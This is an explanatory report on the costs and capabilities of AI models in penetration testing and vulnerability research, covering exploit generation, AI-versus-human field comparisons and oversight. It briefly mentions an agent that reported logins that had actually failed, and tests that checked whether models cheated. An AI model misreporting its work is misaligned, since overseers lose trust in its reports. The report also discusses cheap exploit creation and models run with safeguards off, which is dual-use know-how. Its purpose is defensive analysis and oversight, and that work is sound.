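# How AI lowers the cost of offensive security work, and what that means for oversight

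## What is offensive security work, and why has it been expensive?

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems with the owner's permission, to find and fix weaknesses before criminals or hostile states use them. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. The best-known form of offensive security is the penetration test, an authorised attack on a defined set of systems that ends in a report of confirmed weaknesses. *The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (Curtis and Eisty, 2025), a review of 58 studies, dates the first methodical tests to the late 1960s and early 1970s.

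Offensive security work has long depended on scarce specialists who charge by the day. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2008, set out the standard American method. It describes penetration testing as "labor-intensive" and says it takes great expertise to keep the risk to the tested systems low. Because of the cost and possible harm, NIST thought one test a year might be enough. AI models now do parts of the job for small sums. People disagree about whether this makes the experts cheaper or unnecessary, which is hard to settle without knowing what clients have been paying for.

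### One test, from agreement to repair

NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The client also has to arrange permission before the test and fix any flaws found afterward.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme that approves companies to test public-sector systems. Under its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), a test starts with a scoping meeting between the managers responsible for the risk, technical staff who know where the organisation's network ends, and a qualified leader from the testing company. They agree on the system to test, the threats to consider, the types of test and the duration. The company describes its tools so that the client knows they are safe, and warns that "no security testing is without risk". If the client wants a critical component left alone, the testers have to judge its security another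 way, such as by comparing its version number with lists of known flaws. Senior people on both sides spend hours on this work before anyone has found a flaw.

The client may also need permission from other organisations. Under the UK government's guidance for digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, a team needs explicit consent from any supplier whose software it wants to include in the test. The team's agreement with the testers should free them from liability for disruption and require them to stop immediately if they cause any.

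An Iowa case shows how unclear permission can make security testing costly. In 2019 the state's Judicial Branch hired Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn to test its networks and buildings, including by covert entry at night. According to their *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), officers who answered an alarm at the county courthouse checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived and had them jailed on felony charges that carried up to seven years in prison. They had written permission from the state, but the sheriff's position, as Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports it, was that only he could authorise such work in that building. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, put the payment to the two men at $600,000. The same dispute over who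 can give permission can arise when a company wants to test servers it rents from someone else.

Once they have permission, the testers survey the systems to learn what machines exist, what runs on them and which parts an outsider can reach. Part of the cost is time spent waiting for the client to create test accounts, issue certificates and name staff whom the testers can call. The testers then search for weaknesses. Automated scanners quickly compare the survey with databases of known flaws, but NIST warns that they raise many false alarms and miss some flaws. Manual testing can find new or obscure flaws that scanners overlook, but it is much slower. Curtis and Eisty describe the traditional job as trying one line of attack after another, most of which fail, on networks that keep getting larger and more complicated.

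A scanner's alert shows only that a flaw may exist. A tester confirms the flaw by exploiting it, which is the part of the job most likely to break something. NIST notes that a test may damage or disable systems, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. A good part of a senior tester's fee pays for judgment about when to stop. The NCSC forbids deliberate damage and requires the testing company and client to stay in contact throughout, so that both know which tests are running.

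Triage means checking the reported weaknesses, discarding the false ones and ranking the rest. CHECK testers have to combine a flaw's published severity score with the harm an attack would do to the client and the client's existing protections, so the same flaw may rate high in one organisation and low in another. The NCSC lets companies use automated scanners, but a company that relies heavily on them without interpreting the results fails the standard.

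The report then gives managers a summary in plain language, and gives engineers the affected machines, the evidence and a remedy for each weakness. A named team leader signs it off. The testers remove what they left on the client's systems, and the client checks that they have. Because the report in effect lists ways to break into the client's systems, UK government teams have to restrict who sees it.

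Qualysec, a security testing firm, estimates that a test takes one to two weeks for planning, a total of 10 to 15 days for survey, analysis and exploitation, and one to two weeks for the report. These are one vendor's rules of thumb, but if they are roughly right, about half the schedule would remain even if a tool did all the hands-on work instantly.

The client is responsible for repairs, which the tester's fee doesn't cover, and often leaves them unfinished. A careful client also pays for a retest, in which testers try the same weaknesses again to see whether the repairs hold. According to figures that SecurityBrief UK reports from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, a typical client fixes 86% of the high-risk weaknesses that testers report, but only 52% of all reported weaknesses within five years. While 57% of senior executives believed that their organisation consistently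 met its repair deadlines, only 15% of security practitioners agreed. If an organisation already has a backlog like this, a cheaper way to find flaws mostly makes the backlog longer.

### What a human test costs

The price of a test is a day rate times the number of tester-days. Pen Test Partners' price list for the UK government, *PTP Penetration Testing* (2026), gives day rates of £1,200 for most services, £1,300 for cloud systems and £1,500 for hardware, before tax. The scoping process fixes the number of days. LRQA's *Essential Guide to Penetration Testing* (2025) puts the average engagement at about £7,500, which would buy about six days at Pen Test Partners' lowest rate.

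American figures are higher. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI testing tools, puts the typical cost of a test at $10,000 to $20,000. Khalil's *How Much Does a Penetration Test Cost in 2026?* gives $5,000 to $50,000 for most tests. Khalil warns that a quote below about $4,000 usually means an automated scan, and cites US government contract data with a median rate of about $156 an hour for penetration testers. At that rate, $10,000 to $20,000 pays for 64 to 128 hours, or 8 to 16 working days for one person.

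Most of these numbers come from companies that sell tests, and they vary mainly because clients want different amounts tested. More importantly, the price limits how much gets tested at all. Synack's *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?* gives an average of $18,300 per test and estimates that most organisations cover only about 32% of their exposed systems each time. Synack sells continuous testing, so it has a reason to stress this gap, but NIST's advice to test once a year also suggests that testing is limited.

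A fair comparison between these sums and the price of AI testing has to cover the same work. The bill for an AI run usually covers tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and price model use. The price of human testing also includes scoping, triage, a signed report and professional insurance.

### Red teams, vulnerability research and the common skill

A penetration test looks for weaknesses in a particular set of systems. A red team, a group that imitates a real attacker, tests an organisation's defences as a whole, including whether staff notice the attack. Red teams therefore tend to work covertly, with the knowledge of senior management but not of the IT department. According to NIST's summary of its method, *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), covert testing takes longer and costs more because the testers have to stay hidden. It will not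 find every weakness, but it gives a better picture of how secure the organisation is on an ordinary day.

Vulnerability research examines a piece of software, regardless of who runs it. The researcher usually works on a private copy and looks for flaws that nobody has reported, and one discovery may matter to every organisation that uses the program. With no live system to break and often no client to consult, the researcher avoids much of what makes a penetration test slow, so vulnerability research is probably the easiest kind of offensive security work to automate.

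All of this work relies on the same skill, which attackers also use. The UK government's *Penetration testing* describes testers as using "the tools and techniques that an adversary might employ". NIST includes ways of evading detection in the knowledge a tester needs. Unlike attackers, testers have permission and work within limits. Some of the official definitions collected in NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry specify that assessors work under "specific constraints". Security people call an ability that serves both defenders and attackers a dual-use capability. An AI model that can confirm a flaw for a bank's testers can also confirm it for a thief, and the technical content of the two requests may be identical.

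### Three claims about what AI changes

People who say AI has made hacking cheap may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim about cost is that AI lets the same experts do the same work for less money. Time records would support this if they showed fewer expert hours per confirmed weakness with no loss of quality. Lower prices would also support it, but so far they are hard to find. Jones (2026), in *CREST Research*, reports on a survey by CREST, a body that accredits testing firms, in which 69% of 62 security companies across 19 countries used AI in penetration testing. Some participants at a related discussion had cut preparation and reporting from weeks to days. Many firms used the time they saved for deeper or broader tests instead of lowering their prices, and the staff and checks needed to use AI safely could raise costs in the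 short term. Prices may therefore not reflect the full gain, since clients may be getting more for the same money.

The skill claim is that people with less training can now do what only experts could do before. Testing it requires measuring uplift, the improvement in a person's results that comes from having AI. A convincing study would randomly assign novices to do the same tasks with or without AI and compare both groups with experts. Curtis and Eisty describe one system designed to let novice engineers perform like seasoned professionals, but that design goal is not evidence of uplift.

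The autonomy claim is that AI agents can do this work without a person. Agents are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Much of the early evidence came from capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking exercises in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Mai and colleagues object that such tasks often include hints and only one service to attack, the vulnerable one. They built 510 target machines, most of them running harmless services beside the flawed one, and gave the agents only the network range. Existing agents took control of almost none of the machines. The researchers' own agent completed more than eight times as many of these realistic tasks as the best earlier agents. Those results date from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, but the objection to easy tasks still holds. A cyber range, a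 simulated network on which an attack takes many steps, is a harder test. Even there, breaking in doesn't include agreeing the scope of the work, weighing the harm to a client or writing a report that someone would sign.

*AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a later CREST study of 26 firms that imitate specific attackers, mainly for financial companies. Of these firms, 81% used AI beyond the experimental stage. However, none of the 11 regulated firms that answered the question let AI carry out testing on its own, and one commercial firm did. In CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, only 9% of organisations reported using autonomous agents. Clients have also grown warier. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a 20-point fall in the share of organisations that rely on AI automation alone.

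These figures reflect what firms permit and what clients trust. A regulated firm may forbid a capable tool because it cannot guarantee that the tool will stay within scope, or because client data would be sent outside the firm. Criminals have neither concern, so low adoption among professionals is weak evidence of what the same tools could do for an attacker.

### Who oversees the work

Oversight of human testing depends largely on vetting testers and holding them responsible for their work. Testers in the NCSC's CHECK scheme need security clearance and a professional title, and a named leader answers for the team's conduct. According to the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), companies also submit their reports on all but the most highly classified systems, and the NCSC samples them for quality. An AI tool can't hold a clearance or face professional consequences, so more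 of the burden falls on four kinds of overseer.

A model's developer decides who may use it and which requests it will refuse. The claim about skill is the most relevant to this decision, because the harm an unvetted user could do depends on how much skill the work still requires. Developers lose this control when they release an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it independently.

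A public evaluator, such as a government AI institute, measures what models can do and how much they help people of different skill levels. Its results are only as good as its tasks, for the reasons Mai and colleagues give.

The deploying agency is the public body that runs a tool on systems it is responsible for. It takes on the client's old duties of consent, continuity planning and repair, and some of the tester's duties, such as keeping the agent within scope and sorting its findings. In the United States, it may also need an authorisation to operate, which is a formal decision to accept the risk of running a given system.

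The auditing body, such as a national audit office or an inspector general, checks the agency from outside and relies on what the agency wrote down at the time. For tests that involve AI, Pogorelec says providers need to record automated actions, interventions by practitioners and the decisions that affected the engagement.

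## What does it cost to have AI search for and test software flaws?

Published prices for AI security work range from about $4 for one successful run to $20,000 for a whole search, and much of the spread comes from differences in what publishers counted. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its figures call for caution because it sells the models it tested, but for its largest searches it reported both the number of runs and the total cost, which makes it possible to estimate the cost per finding.

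### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report using Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, to search OpenBSD's source code for unknown flaws. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. One run, which cost under $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network. The search produced several dozen other findings.

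The $50 figure is accurate but not useful for budgeting. Carlini and colleagues point out that it "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A buyer who wanted that flaw would have had to pay for runs until one found it.

If every run costs *c* and has the same chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, the expected cost of finding it is *c* ÷ *p*. Here *c* is about $20 and the best estimate of *p* is one in a thousand, which again gives $20,000. But one success in a thousand runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180, so the expected cost could be as low as $3,600 or as high as about $800,000. Even this range is rough, because the runs started from different files and so didn't all have the same chance of finding the flaw.

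The $20,000 paid for the whole search, so it makes more sense to spread it over all the useful findings than to charge it to one flaw. If there were 40 findings in all, the average was $500 each before anyone checked them. Clients already pay human testers for the whole search, including the days when they find nothing.

American penetration tests also typically cost up to $20,000, but much of the work covered by that price isn't needed for vulnerability research like the OpenBSD search.

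The price of a finding also depends on how thoroughly others have searched the code. Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a video-processing program that researchers have tested heavily for years. They found several important flaws, but the one they describe in most detail, which had gone unnoticed for 16 years, would be hard to exploit. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports 407 findings by nine government organisations for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Their code had probably received less outside scrutiny than OpenBSD's. The 407 include weaknesses that the organisations already knew about and had protected against, so each new and useful finding cost more than £32.

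### Exploits for flaws already disclosed

A flaw that has been disclosed and patched, called an N-day, remains dangerous because many machines go without the patch for weeks. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. Turning that comparison into a working exploit used to take scarce experts a long time.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured what this work costs with AI. They gave each model three attempts at each of 21 flaws in the core of Windows, which Microsoft had disclosed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Within six hours, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 18 of the 21, at a total cost of about $2,200, or $122 per proof of concept. Each one was code that triggered the flaw and crashed the machine, which showed that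 an attacker could reach the flaw but gave the attacker no control.

Full exploits, which turned an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine, were rarer and more expensive. Mythos Preview produced eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. That price applies to the eight exploits, not the 18 successes, and combining the two figures would make working exploits look more than twice as common as they were. Xiao and colleagues do not break down the $15,700, so it is unclear whether it includes the $2,200 spent on the crashes. If it does not, the total comes to about $2,240 per exploit.

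The April tests produced a similar price. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic turned a known Linux flaw into a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. However, this was one of two exploits that Carlini and colleagues chose to write up from more than 20 successes, so its price has some of the same problem as that of the $50 run. The Windows average is better evidence because it comes from a fixed set of flaws.

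Khalil cites a median rate of $156 an hour for penetration testers on US government contracts. At that rate, $2,000 pays for about 13 hours of work. Expert testers told Carlini and colleagues that some of the exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Two weeks at the same rate would cost about $12,500, or about six times as much. This comparison is only a guide, because the experts were talking about other exploits and specialists in this work may well charge more than ordinary testers.

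Using a weaker model may not save money. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, crashed Windows through 15 of the 21 flaws, but none of the spending on it in that test produced a full exploit. Reliability also affects cost. In a parallel test on 18 patched flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview crashed the program in all 50 of its attempts for seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. Once a model succeeds nearly every time, the hindsight problem disappears, and one success costs about as much as one run.

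The low prices also undermine the common practice of ranking repairs by how likely each flaw is to be exploited. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those, and a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to ratings calibrated to human researchers. An organisation that puts off a repair because an exploit would take too much effort is relying on an outdated estimate of that effort.

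### The cost of a confirmed finding

A model's bill pays for reports of flaws, and the owner of the software needs confirmed ones. A fairer price is:

**cost per confirmed finding = (model spending + checking hours × hourly rate) ÷ findings that survive checking**

Carlini and colleagues report what it cost to run the model on OpenBSD, but not how long experts took to check the reports, and they give only a rough count, "several dozen." This estimate therefore assumes that the search produced 40 reports, 36 survived checking, and experts charged $156 an hour. The result depends heavily on how long an expert needs to check each report.

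| Checking time per report | Model spending | Checking cost | Cost per confirmed finding | Labour's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $20,000 | $6,240 | $729 | 24% |
| 8 hours | $20,000 | $49,920 | $1,942 | 71% |
| 20 hours | $20,000 | $124,800 | $4,022 | 86% |

Labour becomes the larger part of the cost when each report takes more than 3.2 hours to check. A $20,000 bill spread over 40 reports is $500 each, which equals 3.2 hours of labour at $156 an hour. The actual bill was under $20,000, so the threshold is a little lower. False reports raise the cost per confirmed finding because experts have to check them too. If each report took eight hours and only half of the 40 were confirmed, that cost would rise from $1,942 to about $3,500.

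How long checking takes depends on the kind of flaw. Many of the flaws in the Anthropic tests were memory-handling errors, which an existing tool can confirm automatically. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 reports from an earlier model, and all of them described real flaws. No such automatic test exists for a flaw in a program's logic, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, so somebody has to work out what the program was supposed to do.

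Even when a flaw is real, someone has to judge how serious it is. Anthropic paid outside experts to do this before it contacted the software's maintainers. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, and were within one level in 98%. If agreement stays this high, owners could reasonably check a sample instead of every report, and Carlini and colleagues say they may eventually have to relax their own review. That would lower labour costs, but maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, would have to deal with more of the mistakes.

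Selected organisations given early access to the model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing also had good results. Anthropic reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, with a false alarm rate that its team considered better than human testers'. Even so, spending an hour on each bug would take one person about a working year.

In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's research platform. They tried having a model read the source code, letting an agent freely probe the running system, and having a security researcher direct a model and approve each step. Reading the source code took the least effort to start and produced the most reports marked "high" or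 "critical". It then took the most human time of the three, because an experienced engineer had to review the reports and found that many were less serious than the model had rated them or couldn't be exploited. Some described deliberate design choices.

One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens, and the whole two-week project used under £1,000 in tokens. AISI does not give a figure for staff time, but several teams took part. Even one person working full time for the two weeks, at the £1,200 a day that Pen Test Partners charges the UK government, would have cost £12,000, at least twelve times the token bill.

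*Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan* (Smith, 2026) reports a more extreme estimate from the security vendor Contrast Security: about $315 in tokens for an AI scan of two million lines of code, and $128,000 to sort the results. A vendor's estimate deserves little weight on its own, but AISI's experience at least points in the same direction.

### Spending more on one attempt

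Whoever runs an agent partly controls the cost of an attempt by limiting how many tokens the agent may use. A higher limit lets the agent follow more leads, test more guesses and recover from more mistakes. With older models, the extra spending was often wasted because they lost track of what they had already tried.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' hacking abilities, let models use many more tokens than usual. Models released from November 2025 onwards benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual number. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

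AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. It illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds a little over five points. Another doubling, for roughly five more points, would take an additional 50 million tokens.

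Irregular therefore suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is very high when each attempt has a tiny allowance, because almost none succeed. It falls as the allowance grows, then rises again as the agent uses more of it on attempts that have already gone wrong. In AISI's illustration, if every attempt used its full allowance, a success would take 40 million tokens at the 2-million limit and 167 million at the 50-million limit. Cost per success would be lowest with an allowance of about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds less than 8% of the time.

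The calculation averages over many tasks, but a task that needs 30 million tokens of continuous work can't be completed in short attempts, no matter how many someone pays for. A defender searching a large amount of code may therefore do best with many short runs, while someone trying to break into one well-protected target may have to pay for long ones. An evaluator who stops at a few million tokens to save money may conclude that a model lacks an ability that an attacker could buy for the price of a meal.

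A many-step attack on a whole network costs more, though still not much. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites figures from an AISI paper on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The best run by Claude Opus 4.6, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $80, took around 10 hours and completed 22 of the 32 steps. According to AISI, Mythos Preview later finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so a buyer would have had to pay for more than three attempts, on average, to get one complete attack.

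### How fast the model's share is shrinking

These prices are all from one moment, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

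None of the five tests involves security. The closest security figure comes from *The falling cost of a hack* by Xint, a company that sells AI security testing. Xint tried several models on one serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An early attempt took 25 hours and $350 and didn't find the flaw. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and by September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The cost fell faster than Epoch AI's average, but this is only one flaw, and Xint knew it was there. A searcher who didn't know that would also have paid to run models on code with no flaws.

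Buyers' bills may not fall at anything like these rates. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices for AI models. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by about half in a year. But the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and their token use grew faster than token prices fell.

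These findings are compatible because Roodman and Bye hold the score fixed and look for the cheapest model that reaches it, whereas many buyers move to a newer model that runs for longer. Security teams have good reason to do the same, since longer runs find more flaws. Once a team has fixed the flaws that a $20 run can find, the remaining ones are harder to find, so the next search may cost as much as the last even though tokens are cheaper.

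Suppose the OpenBSD search became 13 times cheaper, at about $1,540. With eight hours of checking per report, the cost of a confirmed finding would fall by about a quarter, from $1,942 to $1,429, and labour would make up 97% of the total. Checking would cost more than the search if it took over 15 minutes per report. Even cheaper models would then make little difference unless they also took over some of the checking.

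### What the bills leave out

Organisations seldom publish the cost of failed searches, so published prices will tend to look lower than what a typical buyer pays for useful results. An organisation that runs three $20,000 searches and gets useful results from one has spent $60,000 on those results. Carlini and colleagues mention that several thousand scans of Linux found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network but produced no working exploit for any of them, and they give no cost for that work.

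The $15,700 in model charges also excludes engineers' time for set-up. Xiao and colleagues could reuse testing software from Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, but the Windows tests also required building special virtual machines and automatic checks that the model hadn't cheated. A first-time buyer would have to build or buy something similar. At AISI, the methods that took more preparation gave more reliable results, so a buyer who skimps on set-up may have to do more checking later.

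Supervision costs little when an agent works on a private copy that it can safely crash. On a live system, somebody has to watch the agent and be ready to stop it. A human supervisor at £1,200 per eight-hour day costs £150 an hour, as much as all the tokens AISI's model used to find its five-step attack. Repairing the flaws costs extra. When Carlini and colleagues published their account, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

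Criminals don't have many of these costs. They don't need to rank hundreds of reports, write them up or repair anything, and they can most easily check an exploit by trying it. They do have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which Xiao and colleagues priced. They also need a model that will do the work, and the Anthropic researchers ran their public models with the safeguards turned off. For turning a published patch into an exploit, though, the token bill is probably closer to an attacker's full cost than to a defender's.

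## Which parts of a professional tester's job can AI do, and which still need an expert?

Over one day, the better AI agents can survey a large network and find serious flaws about as well as a good professional. Experts still do most of the work of checking the agents' reports, deciding which flaws matter, and fixing them.

The most direct comparison comes from Stanford University. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents attack the same live university network, with the university's permission. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second. In *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, Jones (2025) announced that such agents can outperform most professionals "at a fraction of the cost". The ranking is believable,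 but the best-known price, $18 an hour compared with $60 for a professional, is for a version of ARTEMIS that ranked in the middle of the participants.

### Ten professionals on a live network

The network served a computer science department and had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnetworks, seven of them open to the internet. The university already scanned it every month for known flaws and set deadlines for repairs. Each tester, human or AI, started with the access of an ordinary student.

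The researchers recruited the ten professionals through referrals and professional groups. Several had found serious flaws in programs with hundreds of thousands of users, and one ran a penetration testing firm. Each received $2,000 and could actively work for up to ten hours, spread over four days. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS, which used different AI models, for 16 hours each but scored only the first ten.

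They also tried six existing agent set-ups, which did much worse. Two refused the task and one stalled while surveying the network, so those three found nothing. The other three stopped early, one of them within 20 minutes, and mostly reported the kind of flaw that an automated scanner finds.

Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical difficulty. A critical flaw was worth 8 points, a high-severity flaw 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and a purely informational one 1. For difficulty, the researchers rated how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*), each from 1 to 10:

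**points for a finding = severity + *D* + *E* if the tester exploited the flaw, or severity + *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed it**

A critical flaw with a rating of 3 on both scales therefore earned 14 points with a working exploit and 10.4 without one. Professional testers usually look for the easiest serious flaws first, because attackers do. Lin and colleagues instead rewarded harder work, so the final ranking depends partly on that choice.

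The winning professional scored 111.4. The better version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2, ahead of professionals who scored 90.0 and 85.8. It submitted 11 reports, of which nine were valid and five described critical flaws. Ranked only by valid findings, it would have come third, behind two professionals with 13 each.

ARTEMIS led the next professional by 5.2 points, less than the value of one more critical flaw. Luck also mattered, because the professionals' findings overlapped little. Their 69 valid reports covered 49 different flaws, most of which were each found by only one or two people. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample, with ten people and one run of each version, was too small for a proper statistical test. The result places ARTEMIS among the stronger professionals but doesn't support a more exact ranking.

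Conditions were also easier than in a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, which usually takes one to two weeks.

### What $18 and $60 an hour buy

The $18 version also submitted 11 reports, but only six (55%) were valid. It ranked seventh among the 15 entrants that submitted reports and beat five of the ten professionals, one of them by 0.2 points. The second-place version cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional rate.

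The table shows the cost per valid finding over ten hours. The last column includes the cost of paying one person a tester's wage to watch the agent throughout.

| Tester | Cost for ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding | With a watcher at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, $18 version | $182 | 6 | $30 | $130 |
| ARTEMIS, $59 version | $590 | 9 | $66 | $132 |
| Average professional, $60 | $600 | 6.9 | $87 | no watcher |
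| Best professional, $60 | $600 | 13 | $46 | no watcher |

Excluding supervision, both versions cost less per valid finding than the average professional, but the version that came second cost more than the winning professional. The winner's figure of $46 per valid finding assumes ten hours of work, which understates the effort because that person had studied the network before timing began. The other professional with 13 valid findings also cost $46 per finding.

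The cost comparison should include a watcher because the researchers used one. A member of their team followed the agents at all times, ready to stop a session, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. No agent went out of scope. The watchers were computer science students trained by the IT department, and they may well have cost less than $60 an hour. For the $59 version to match the average professional, a full-time watcher would have to cost no more than about $19 an hour, or one $60 watcher would have to cover four runs at once. Any saving therefore depends on how many agents one person can safely watch, which the researchers did not try to measure.

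False reports also narrow the cost gap. The researchers rejected two of the professionals' 71 reports and seven of ARTEMIS's 22. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spent an hour checking each report, the cost per valid finding would come to between $139 and $149 for both versions of ARTEMIS and the average professional, not counting pay for a watcher.

The hourly rate used for professionals may also make human testers look too cheap. Lin and colleagues derived $60 from an average American tester's salary of about $125,000, which leaves out overheads, idle time and the testing firm's profit. Their own participants received $2,000 for up to ten hours' work, or at least $200 an hour. At $200 an hour, a valid finding cost $290 from the average professional and $154 from the best one, so ARTEMIS was cheaper even when closely supervised. The same tool could therefore save money for a client that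 hires outside testers but not for a company with testers on its staff.

The study used models from 2025, and newer ones are more capable. Lower model prices alone wouldn't change the comparison much. Even if the models had been free, the $59-an-hour version, with a person supervising it at $60 an hour, would still have cost $67 per valid finding. Larger savings would require more valid findings per hour or less supervision.

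### Finding the right place to look

ARTEMIS was better than people at following up several leads at once. One of the strongest professionals noticed a badly protected directory server and meant to come back to it, but never did. ARTEMIS investigated such leads immediately. Both versions of ARTEMIS also got into an old server that none of the ten professionals could get into, because their modern browsers would not load its login page.

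ARTEMIS worked through text commands and had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through its graphical interface, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the machine's settings and moved on. It also reported logging in to systems that had rejected its password and sent it back to the login page, which a person would have recognised at a glance. Agents that can operate a graphical interface should make fewer of these mistakes.

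A harder problem was judging which leads deserved more time. After finding one flaw, the best professionals tended to use it to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and look elsewhere. The researchers then gave the $18 version hints of varying detail about four flaws that it had missed but people had found. It found each flaw at least once, but with vague hints it often reported something minor on the same machine instead. So it could do the technical work, but often needed somebody to guide it.

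Newer models have the same weakness to some degree. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of agents on simulated networks, found that most did much better at attacking websites when told which addresses contained the flaws. They still struggled to explore and to plan over many steps. But one model, GPT-5.5, found a previously unknown flaw in a popular program.

*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. Agents handled the separate stages of a test well but often lost track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages. On one benchmark, only 31% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. In the laboratory, a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best rival reached them in three. But on Stanford's live network, Incalmo stalled at the survey stage.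 A high laboratory score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can test a real organisation.

Linking the stages may not require a human expert for long. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. Many of the failures in the review came from weaker models.

### Why the cheapest scan took the most expert time

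A test on a live network shows whether an agent can find a way in, but AISI's two-week exercise on a copy of its own research platform shows more about what the experts had to do afterwards. The team assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach colleagues' data or steal credentials. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but no real data.

The five-step route that one model found for under £150 is good evidence of the model's skill. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but judged it unintuitive and unlikely to come up in a routine review. An agent working alone found the underlying weakness, and so did a security researcher directing a model step by step, so the expert's guidance wasn't necessary for the discovery in this case.

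Having the model read the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time because the reports were so noisy. In some, the model described a weakness without checking whether another part of the system blocked it, and one did. A second model filtered some of the reports, but the team's engineers still had to compare the results with the code and the running system.

That work required AISI's most experienced engineers. Someone new to the platform could have started the scan, but would not have known why the team had built the system that way. The scan cost under £1,000 in tokens but created a lot of work for the people whose time was scarcest. AISI's staff test models' hacking abilities for a living, so an ordinary public body would probably have found the sorting harder.

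Tuning an agent to be more cautious can make it miss more real flaws. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) compared several testing agents and found that those that discovered more real flaws could also raise more false alarms, while the more precise ones could miss many flaws. Results also varied from run to run. An organisation that wants to catch most of its flaws should expect to pay someone to sort the real ones from the false alarms. If it can't afford that, it has to accept that it will miss more.

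### The queue for repairs

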